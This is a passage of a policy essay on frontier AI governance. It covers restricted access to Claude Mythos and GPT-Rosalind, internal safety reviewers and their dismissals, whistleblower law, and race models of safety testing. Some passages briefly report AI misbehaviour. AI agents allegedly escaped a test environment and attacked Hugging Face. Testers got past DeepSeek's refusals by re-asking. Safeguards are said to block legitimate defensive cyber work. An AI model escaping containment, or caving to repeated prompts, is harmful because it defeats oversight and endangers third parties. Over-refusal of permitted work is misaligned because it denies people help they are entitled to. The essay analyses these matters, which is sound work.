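Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when Poireault's article appeared. But a month earlier, on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) had conceded part of the criticism, writing that its partners had found many flaws but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". On its dashboard it adds that patches take a long time to create and so lag behind progress. It plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for the more serious flaws in January 2027, according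 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A short deadline might make maintainers work faster, but it might also reveal flaws that they haven't had time to fix.

### What do people lose while they wait?

Some of the losses fall on defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". A security worker at a small company who hasn't passed the program's vetting therefore gets little help from these models, while a criminal can use an open-weight model for anything it can do. As open-weight models improve, such restrictions hurt honest users more and criminals less.

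The losses in medicine are harder to estimate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a model for biology and drug discovery on 16 April. OpenAI first offered the model only to approved business customers in the United States, and worked with companies such as Amgen and Moderna. Eligible organisations in other countries had to wait almost five months, until 11 September.

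OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, on unpublished RNA sequences. The model had ten attempts at predicting what the sequences do, and its best attempt beat more than 95 percent of earlier scores by human experts. But on LABBench2, a set of common research tasks, it outperformed OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 on only six of the 11 tasks. Scientists without access to GPT-Rosalind could still use OpenAI's general models, along with a free plug-in for more than 50 databases and tools. They went without GPT-Rosalind's advantage over GPT-5.4, which was apparently small on many tasks.

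Even a small difference can matter. Suppose a restricted model would bring a drug to patients two months sooner, and the drug saves 6,000 lives a year. Refusing the model to the drug's developers would lead to 1,000 more deaths. Nobody could tell who those patients were, while the victims of an attack would be easy to identify. So apart from lost sales, a company has much less to fear from being too cautious than from a release that goes wrong, and it may underestimate the harm its caution does.

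Outsiders also lose the chance to check what a company claims. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, a June 2026 essay by academic researchers Asawa and Gonzalez, argues that outside evaluations only partly solve this. The companies still choose the evaluators, decide what they may look at and control how much of the result becomes public.

Anthropic has a partial remedy for its reports of software flaws. For each report, it publishes a hash, a kind of fingerprint computed from the full text, which doesn't reveal the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the same text when it published the hash. But outsiders can't check whether the flaw was real or serious until they see the report.

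### Who got Claude Mythos and GPT-Rosalind?

In April, Anthropic named 11 outside partners and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said the partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers could target. In June it added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. They had to meet Anthropic's security criteria (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Anthropic promised priority in later expansions to essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

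Starting with the biggest companies was sensible because their fixes protect the most people. But some partners compete with companies that were not on the list. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

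Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the partners, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Almost anyone would include all three in a list of companies whose software matters, so this doesn't prove favouritism. But a security firm that Anthropic turned down can't tell whether it was rejected on the merits. That is a good reason for an AI company not to choose among competing defenders, even if it chooses honestly.

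Anthropic could reply that somebody had to choose quickly, and that waiting for a public body to agree on criteria would have used up the head start. This argument is convincing for the first few weeks but much less so after seven months. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body bringing together companies and the public sector might eventually be best placed to do such work. In October it began letting security professionals apply for three levels of access, which is fairer than relying on invitations and lobbying, though Anthropic still judges the applications.

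OpenAI's *Request access* requires applicants for GPT-Rosalind to have legitimate research with a clear public benefit, strict control over who can use the model, and good governance, including a named person responsible for safety and protection against misuse by insiders. Applicants must also show a government identity document. These are reasonable precautions for a model that might help someone make a weapon, but small laboratories often lack the staff that large drug companies already have to handle them.

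Access also depends on where a laboratory is. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate plan for academic laboratories, but only at American universities. Applicants elsewhere need a business agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI tells anyone who wants to question a decision to follow the decision notice or contact customer support, and neither is an appeal to someone independent. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments* reports that some developers and government partners who work on pandemic preparedness get the model free, but OpenAI selects these recipients too.

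Access alone does little to help small software projects whose volunteers are already behind on repairs. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* offers free scans to established projects with a critical role in security, and is meant for those that can already keep up with serious reports. New projects usually don't qualify. It makes sense not to send overworked maintainers more reports, but this leaves the projects with the fewest people with little more help than they had before.

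Money and staff probably matter as much as the model for fixing security flaws. Anthropic said in November that it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems, while open-source maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws it reported across 680 projects. The comparison is rough, since many of the internal issues may be minor and a company can repair its own systems without asking anyone. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August, almost nine times what the company had donated in April. The fund could help more than wider access to the model would, if it pays people to check reports and write fixes.

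### What if the strongest models stay inside a few companies?

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed keeping future frontier models internal and selling only products built with them. This would prevent customers from misusing the models directly, but it would make the companies very powerful. A company with the only model that can break into most networks would have an ability that few governments have. It could also use the model to develop the next one, so its lead might grow. METR estimates that AI already speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, which supports this concern.

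The companies would also know far more than their regulators. Asawa and Gonzalez compare AI with nuclear weapons. Governments kept the weapons programmes secret, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and challenge official policy. With AI, fewer and fewer people outside the companies understand how the most capable models work. Asawa and Gonzalez admit that AI is not a nuclear weapon and has many more civilian uses, but if anything, those uses make it more important for outsiders to understand the technology.

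*After Mythos*, an analysis by the American policy group ARI, calls Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview responsible but voluntary, and says little would reliably compel the next developer to do the same. A less scrupulous company would also be free to use such a model in secret, perhaps against its competitors.

A model kept internal can still do harm, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed. Thieves could steal its weights, or an employee could misuse it. If only the developer's staff know what the model can do, outsiders are also less likely to notice that something has gone wrong.

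Many people would still say wide release is worse, because nobody can recall published weights and the safeguards on them are weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by asking a few more times. A government can inspect or fine a handful of companies, but not everyone who has downloaded the weights.

Asawa and Gonzalez worry a great deal about concentrated power, but they also reject unrestricted open weights as a solution. They doubt that governments would allow open models of this strength, or that enough people would pay to train them. They propose public-interest institutions with the money, computing power and staff to do frontier research themselves, so that governments no longer have to rely on AI companies for advice.

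The case against publishing the weights of models with the strongest hacking skills is convincing, at least until defenders have caught up. It does not justify keeping those models entirely internal, because a company can offer hosted access with safeguards and let independent researchers study the models. The case also depends on governments being able to restrain the companies later. They probably could today, but they would be less able to restrain a company whose internal models were years ahead of everyone else's.

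### What would fair access rules contain?

The rules would have to work quickly. A committee that spent three months on each application would use up almost half of a seven-month head start. The developer could therefore make the first choices, as Anthropic did, provided an outside body reviewed them within weeks and could add applicants the developer had passed over. The developer's competitors and business partners should be able to apply directly to that body.

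Applicants should know the criteria for getting access. For software, the most relevant criteria are how many people depend on a system and whether its owner can fix the flaws the model finds. Three volunteers who maintain a component used in thousands of products could therefore get access before a large bank, though they might also need money for repairs. Publishing the criteria would make it easier for an impostor to write a convincing application, so the reviewers should keep some of their identity checks secret.

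Not every applicant needs the same abilities. Someone who studies malware rarely needs a model that writes new exploits, but someone hired to test a company's defences may. According to *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around "legit" cyber use* (claudenews, 2026), Anthropic's three levels of access follow this idea, and in return for access, organisations generally have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. The rules should stop the developer from using that data for anything else, especially when the customer is a competitor.

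Anyone who gets early access should in return report how many flaws they have fixed, and promptly pass on any they find in shared code. Without such reports, outsiders can't tell how well Anthropic's largest partners used their seven months. Some early-access places should also go to independent researchers whom the developer did not choose, since they are the most likely to test its claims.

Restrictions should have an end date. Once an open-weight model can do the same things, withholding a hosted one protects almost nobody, and the developer should have to justify any remaining limits. Under this rule, Anthropic would already have to justify its limits on Mythos 5. It could argue that Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos 5 on only three simulated networks and may be weaker at other kinds of attack, but an outside body should be able to check that.

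## How much can internal ethics and safety reviewers do?

Internal reviewers, the employees and committees who assess a model before release, can examine it earlier and more closely than almost any outsider. They can test it without its safeguards and ask for changes while these are still easy to make. But they work for the executives whose plans they criticise, and few of them can stop a release on their own.

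An ethics reviewer considers whether a product is acceptable, taking into account even harms that are hard to measure, such as unfair treatment of some users. A safety evaluator measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. An internal auditor checks whether colleagues followed the company's procedures. In industries such as banking, internal auditors usually report to the board as well as to management. AI companies employ many evaluators, but the low grades from Stelling and colleagues suggest that they have few auditors.

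Reviewers with the same job title can have very different powers.

| Power | What the reviewer can do | How a company can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend for or against a release | Ignore the advice, or soften it before the decision-makers see it |
| Required sign-off | Withhold an approval that the company's rules demand | Skip the review, or call the release a test |
| Escalation | Take a disagreement to senior executives or the board | Make it bad for the reviewer's career |
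| Veto | Block a release that the executives want | Replace the reviewer or rewrite the rule |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gives advice, while Anthropic needs the approval of its Responsible Scaling Officer. That officer comes close to having a veto, but is also an executive rather than an independent critic.

### What studies of ethics staff found

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people in Silicon Valley they called "ethics owners", who were responsible for ethics across a company but didn't control the teams that built its products. The researchers describe three beliefs that limited this work: that talented engineers can sort out ethical problems themselves, that such problems have technical solutions, and that the market determines how much ethics a company can afford. Ethics owners therefore did best when they could present a problem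 as something engineers could fix at a reasonable cost. That approach works for problems like a faulty filter, but not when the company should cancel the product.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, describes similar difficulties. It draws on interviews with about two dozen people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. Their companies cared mostly about launching products and judged teams by numbers, which ethics staff could rarely supply. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on. They had little formal authority, so they had to persuade product teams one at a time. Whoever raised a problem took a personal risk, which was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

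Ordinary engineers have the same trouble. David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software workers and interviewed 21 for *It's about Power* (2023). Many could identify an ethical problem but lacked the power to resolve it, partly because they couldn't afford to lose their jobs.

These are small samples of volunteers, and unhappy employees may be more willing to talk. Most of the work they describe did not involve weapons or hacking. Today's safety evaluators have an advantage over the people Ali and colleagues interviewed, because they can show an executive test scores or a transcript of a model breaking into a server. But reorganisations are still common. In July 2024, OpenAI reassigned the head of its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, and his successor left the team the following spring. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports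 that the company had by then spread the work across several teams.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, proposes a way for companies to organise internal audits, based on practice in aerospace, medical devices and finance. Auditors would define what they are checking, map the people and risks involved, collect the documents, test the system, and then consider whether the company should release it. The paper illustrates the method with hypothetical products, so it isn't evidence that the method works. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, admit that internal auditors may share their employer's incentives and that careful auditing is slow compared with AI development.

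Two of those authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute about a paper on the risks of language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, sets out the choices a company has to make about such a board, including who sits on it, what resources it gets and whether its decisions are binding. The paper contains no new data, but it discusses boards that failed. At Axon, which makes Taser weapons, the ethics board advised against a trial of Taser-armed drones, and in June 2022 the company announced such drones anyway. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project amid public criticism. The joint resignation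 and bad publicity seem to have had more effect than the board's advice.

### Google's Bard and the joint safety board

In March 2023, two Google reviewers recommended against launching Bard, the company's rival to ChatGPT, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. The New York Times reported in April that Jen Gennai, who ran the group responsible for these reviews, had removed the recommendation from the reviewers' assessment and played down the risks.

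Gennai replied that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the analysis and added more risks to it. She told Bloomberg that she then passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

Gennai may well have been right about the assumptions. But by both accounts, the assessment she passed on no longer contained the reviewers' recommendation. Google could have avoided the dispute by sending executives the original text with Gennai's objections attached. Anthropic now does something similar when it sends its board a Risk Report along with the internal criticism.

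In the other case, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board whose approval was required for major uses of OpenAI's models. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests used OpenAI's models. After the article appeared, it confirmed that some had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

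*The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, reports that OpenAI's directors found out about the tests when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a board meeting and asked about them. Hagey also reports that Altman had told the directors the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

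A sign-off does little if a team can skip it unnoticed. A company could make it harder to skip by blocking its servers from running a new model for customers until the reviewers have recorded their approval. Kokotajlo also said that the joint board did nothing to stop the wider release once it knew about the tests, and a technical block would not solve that problem.

### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

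On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, and that Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

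OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company later said a "thorough investigation" had found clear policy violations. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say publicly what any of the three had done.

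The three answered in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on social media:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, with no details and nothing in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He was working with other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
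- Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking information to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni worked on monitoring, and the three wrote that the article had damaged their own efforts.

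OpenAI replied that each of the three had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

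The public evidence isn't enough to settle the matter. OpenAI may have withheld details to protect its secrets or the privacy of the three, but without those details nobody can answer its accusation. The three have given a much fuller account, though it is their own. Both sides could also be partly right. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so someone might have broken a rule that wasn't clear at the time.

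OpenAI does not punish every unwelcome finding. It dropped GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' concerns only days before the dismissals became public. But it has had similar disputes before. Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that in 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, and that before he was fired he had annoyed managers by warning the board about poor security. OpenAI denied that his warning led to his dismissal.

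In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who had opposed the release of erotic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO.

These cases don't prove retaliation. Safety staff handle confidential material and talk to outsiders, so they have more chances than most employees to break confidentiality rules, and a critic can also be guilty of misconduct. But the company investigated all of these cases itself, and its remaining staff had to take its word for the result. If they don't know what the three did wrong, the cautious choice is to talk less to METR. OpenAI could prevent this without discussing anyone's dismissal by publishing what staff may share with outside evaluators and who can approve exceptions. The three asked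 for such rules in their letter.

### Leaving or staying

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned. He wrote in The Atlantic on 3 October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach guarantees periodic failures and that these failures grow as models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

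Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who built models rather than reviewing them, left Anthropic in September after four months. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. But Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors and was more worried that it would cut corners later. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so it is hard to argue that he left for money, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

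The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this kind of choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). A believable threat to leave makes complaints more effective. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and those who remain complain less.

This may have happened at OpenAI in 2024, when about half of its safety-focused staff left within months, according to Fortune (2024). Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team there, said on leaving that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Robinson made a similar complaint two years later, so the departures don't seem to have changed the culture much. It might have become worse, though, if the staff who left had stayed and kept quiet.

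Hirschman also noticed that people can't fully leave an organisation whose output affects everyone. Parents who move their children from a bad state school to a private one still live among people the state school has educated badly. Likewise, a researcher who quits an AI company is still in danger if its models cause a catastrophe. This can be a good reason to stay and try to prevent the worst, or to leave and fight the company from outside. But Hirschman warned that those who stay can become tame. He gave the example of American officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections, and so found them easy to discount.

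In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He was also recruiting readers for efforts such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI.

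Many people stay because they expect someone less careful to replace them. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff apply the same reasoning to whole companies and feel trapped in a race, according to Euronews (2026). The argument for staying is much more convincing for a reviewer than for someone who builds models. When a pretraining researcher leaves, the company loses a little of its ability to make the next model, at least until it hires someone else. But the next model still comes out if a reviewer leaves, and the company may replace them with someone more agreeable or not at all.

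A reviewer should therefore usually stay as long as the company sometimes acts on the reviews and doesn't ask for anything dishonest. The reviewer should leave when managers repeatedly change the findings, or when the reviewer's name on a report mainly makes an unsafe release look respectable. The public learns nothing from a private resignation, so someone who leaves for these reasons should explain them publicly, as fully as the law allows.

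Employees can also criticise their company publicly without leaving. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His statement carries weight because he still has access to the company's models, but few employees are as senior or as hard to replace as he is.

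Joint statements are safer for everyone else. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories from OpenAI. A company can hardly fire 394 people for signing a letter. However, the letter was addressed to the government, and organising hundreds of signatures about one release is much harder, since only a few people may know about the problem.

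Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, where he remains a reviewer. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He hopes to show that independent checks are possible. METR needs the companies' permission to see their models, but it chooses its own staff.

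### What does the law protect?

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter that this protection doesn't cover many of the dangers of AI, because no law forbids them. Until May 2024, former employees who criticised OpenAI also risked losing their shares, which their exit agreements allowed the company to cancel. OpenAI dropped these terms after Vox reported on them.

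California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has partly filled the gap since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the law's general approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. Employees can help with those checks because they know what a company has left out.

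SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must reasonably believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee every month, and brief their officers and directors on the reports every quarter.

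If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This is a big advantage for the employee, because the company usually holds most of the documents.

SB 53's protection is limited. It probably wouldn't have covered Coxon, whose job was to build models, though other California laws protect any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations to the government. It also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR, even when talking to the evaluator is part of the job. A reviewer in the position of Google's Bard team would have little protection, because a chatbot that gives bad advice is unlikely to cause a catastrophe as the law defines it. A reviewer would have a much better case if a manager softened a report about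 a model's ability to help make weapons, because the act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader in that it sometimes protects people who go to the press, for example if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But most frontier models come from companies in the United States or China.

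Employees also need to know the rules for raising concerns before they have one to raise. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI's later disputes with its safety staff suggest that publishing a policy doesn't settle what employees may say to outsiders as part of their work.

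### What gives a reviewer influence?

Reviewers need to start early. Once a company has announced a launch date, following a recommendation to wait would be expensive and embarrassing, and there may only be time to add a warning. A reviewer who takes part from the start of training can ask for a different test or a tighter limit on internal use, and managers find these requests much easier to accept.

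Reviewers also need to know what the company's models are doing. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped from their test environment. It also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. But if OpenAI's monitoring did miss the escape, the company's reviewers could not have warned anyone about it, however much authority they had.

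A way for reviewers to bypass managers would have helped most in the Bard case. The reviewers had apparently found the problem in time, but their recommendation had to go through a superior who disagreed with it. OpenAI's directors shouldn't have had to learn about the tests in India from a chance meeting in a corridor. Reviewers should be able to send a dissent directly to the board's safety committee, which should have to answer in writing.

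None of this will help if reviewers are afraid to use it. The law gives some of them a good chance of winning a case after they are dismissed, but by then they have lost their access to the model and the company has lost their advice. Companies could protect safety reviewers better by letting someone outside management examine the evidence before dismissing them. If OpenAI had done this in September, the three researchers could have answered specific charges, and their colleagues would have had more reason to believe the result, whatever it was.

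## How does commercial pressure affect the decision?

Executives who read a reviewer's warning also know that if they spend another month on tests, a rival may release a similar model and take their customers. If they skip the tests and something goes wrong, most of the damage falls on people outside the company.

### Two companies in a race

Suppose two companies with equally good, nearly finished models are each deciding whether to run a last round of safety tests. In this example, with invented numbers, the first to release earns 100 and the second earns nothing, but each earns 50 if they release together. A company that skips the tests releases before a rival that runs them. It also causes harm worth 60 but bears only 5 of that itself, through lawsuits and lost customers.

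The table shows what a company has left after paying its share of the harm.

| | The rival tests | The rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests | 50 | 0 |
| The company skips | 95 | 45 |

Skipping the tests leaves a company 45 better off whatever its rival does, so both skip. Each ends up with 45 instead of the 50 it would have had if both had tested. Their models cause 120 of harm, and other people bear 110 of it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise without reckless managers, since both companies may wish that both would test.

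If each company had to bear all 60 of the harm it caused, both would test. If its rival tests, a company would end up with 50 by testing and 40 by skipping. If its rival skips, it would break even by testing and lose 10 by skipping.

Making the companies pay for half the harm would change nothing, because skipping the tests brings in an extra 50 and half the harm is only 30. Bankruptcy also limits what a company can pay. If neither could pay more than 40, both would skip the tests whatever a court might later order. Anthropic raises a similar problem in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warns that an AI catastrophe could cause more damage than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover.

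A smaller reward for being first would also help. If the first company earned 60 and the second 40, skipping testing would earn a company only 10 more, so it would test if it had to bear more than 10 of the harm.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that, in its model, no disaster is large enough to make either company hold back if everyone would suffer from it and the winner gains a big advantage. A company that waits still suffers if its rival causes the disaster, and it has also given up the chance to gain the advantage.

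*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in anyone's interest. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that people may overestimate what the winner gains. This is a fair objection to my two-company table, which covers only one round, because AI companies compete again with every new model. If a company skips its tests this year, its rival may skip them next year. But a rival can only respond to what it can see, and outsiders see little of how thoroughly a company tests.

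### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, work out how much safety each team gives up in a race between any number of teams. The journal AI and Society published the model in 2016. It makes five assumptions:

- Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
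- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins and builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also adds a risk of *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and no team then wants to change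 its safety level. If this formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

Now suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the best team leads the next by *Δ*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by being less safe by *Δ*. This is not worth doing if *s* − *Δ*, the value of winning that way, is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), the value of letting the leader win. The highest safety level at which the leader can still deter the runner-up is therefore *Δ*/*e*, which rises with the size of its lead.

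With *μ* set to 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues modeled a race between AI teams and found that disaster becomes more likely with more teams and more enmity between them. They were surprised to find that it also becomes more likely when teams know how capable they all are. AI companies publish test scores for every major AI model, so they know roughly where their rivals stand. However, the race model doesn't include information about rivals' safeguards, and such information could let companies agree to be careful.

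The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas several AI companies sell models at the same time and release new ones every few months. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also points out that the model gives every firm the same payoff of zero after a disaster. An attack on hospitals would hurt the hospitals much more than the developer, so the developer might be even less careful than the model predicts. But a scandal would hurt the company responsible more than its rivals, which is a reason for care that the model leaves out.

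### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic made the kind of promise that could get a company out of this dilemma, because it did not depend on what rivals did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures cannot keep up.

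Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, it recommends that any developer whose AI can do the work of whole research teams should make a strong case that even attackers backed by leading states could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic checks of its models' behaviour, but does not guarantee that these will be enough.

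Anthropic gave safety as one reason for the change. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons. Its models had come close to thresholds without clearly crossing them, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness. And some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

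Other statements mentioned competition more openly. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The new policy does contain some promises that depend on competitors:

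- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will match their protection, and delay until it does.
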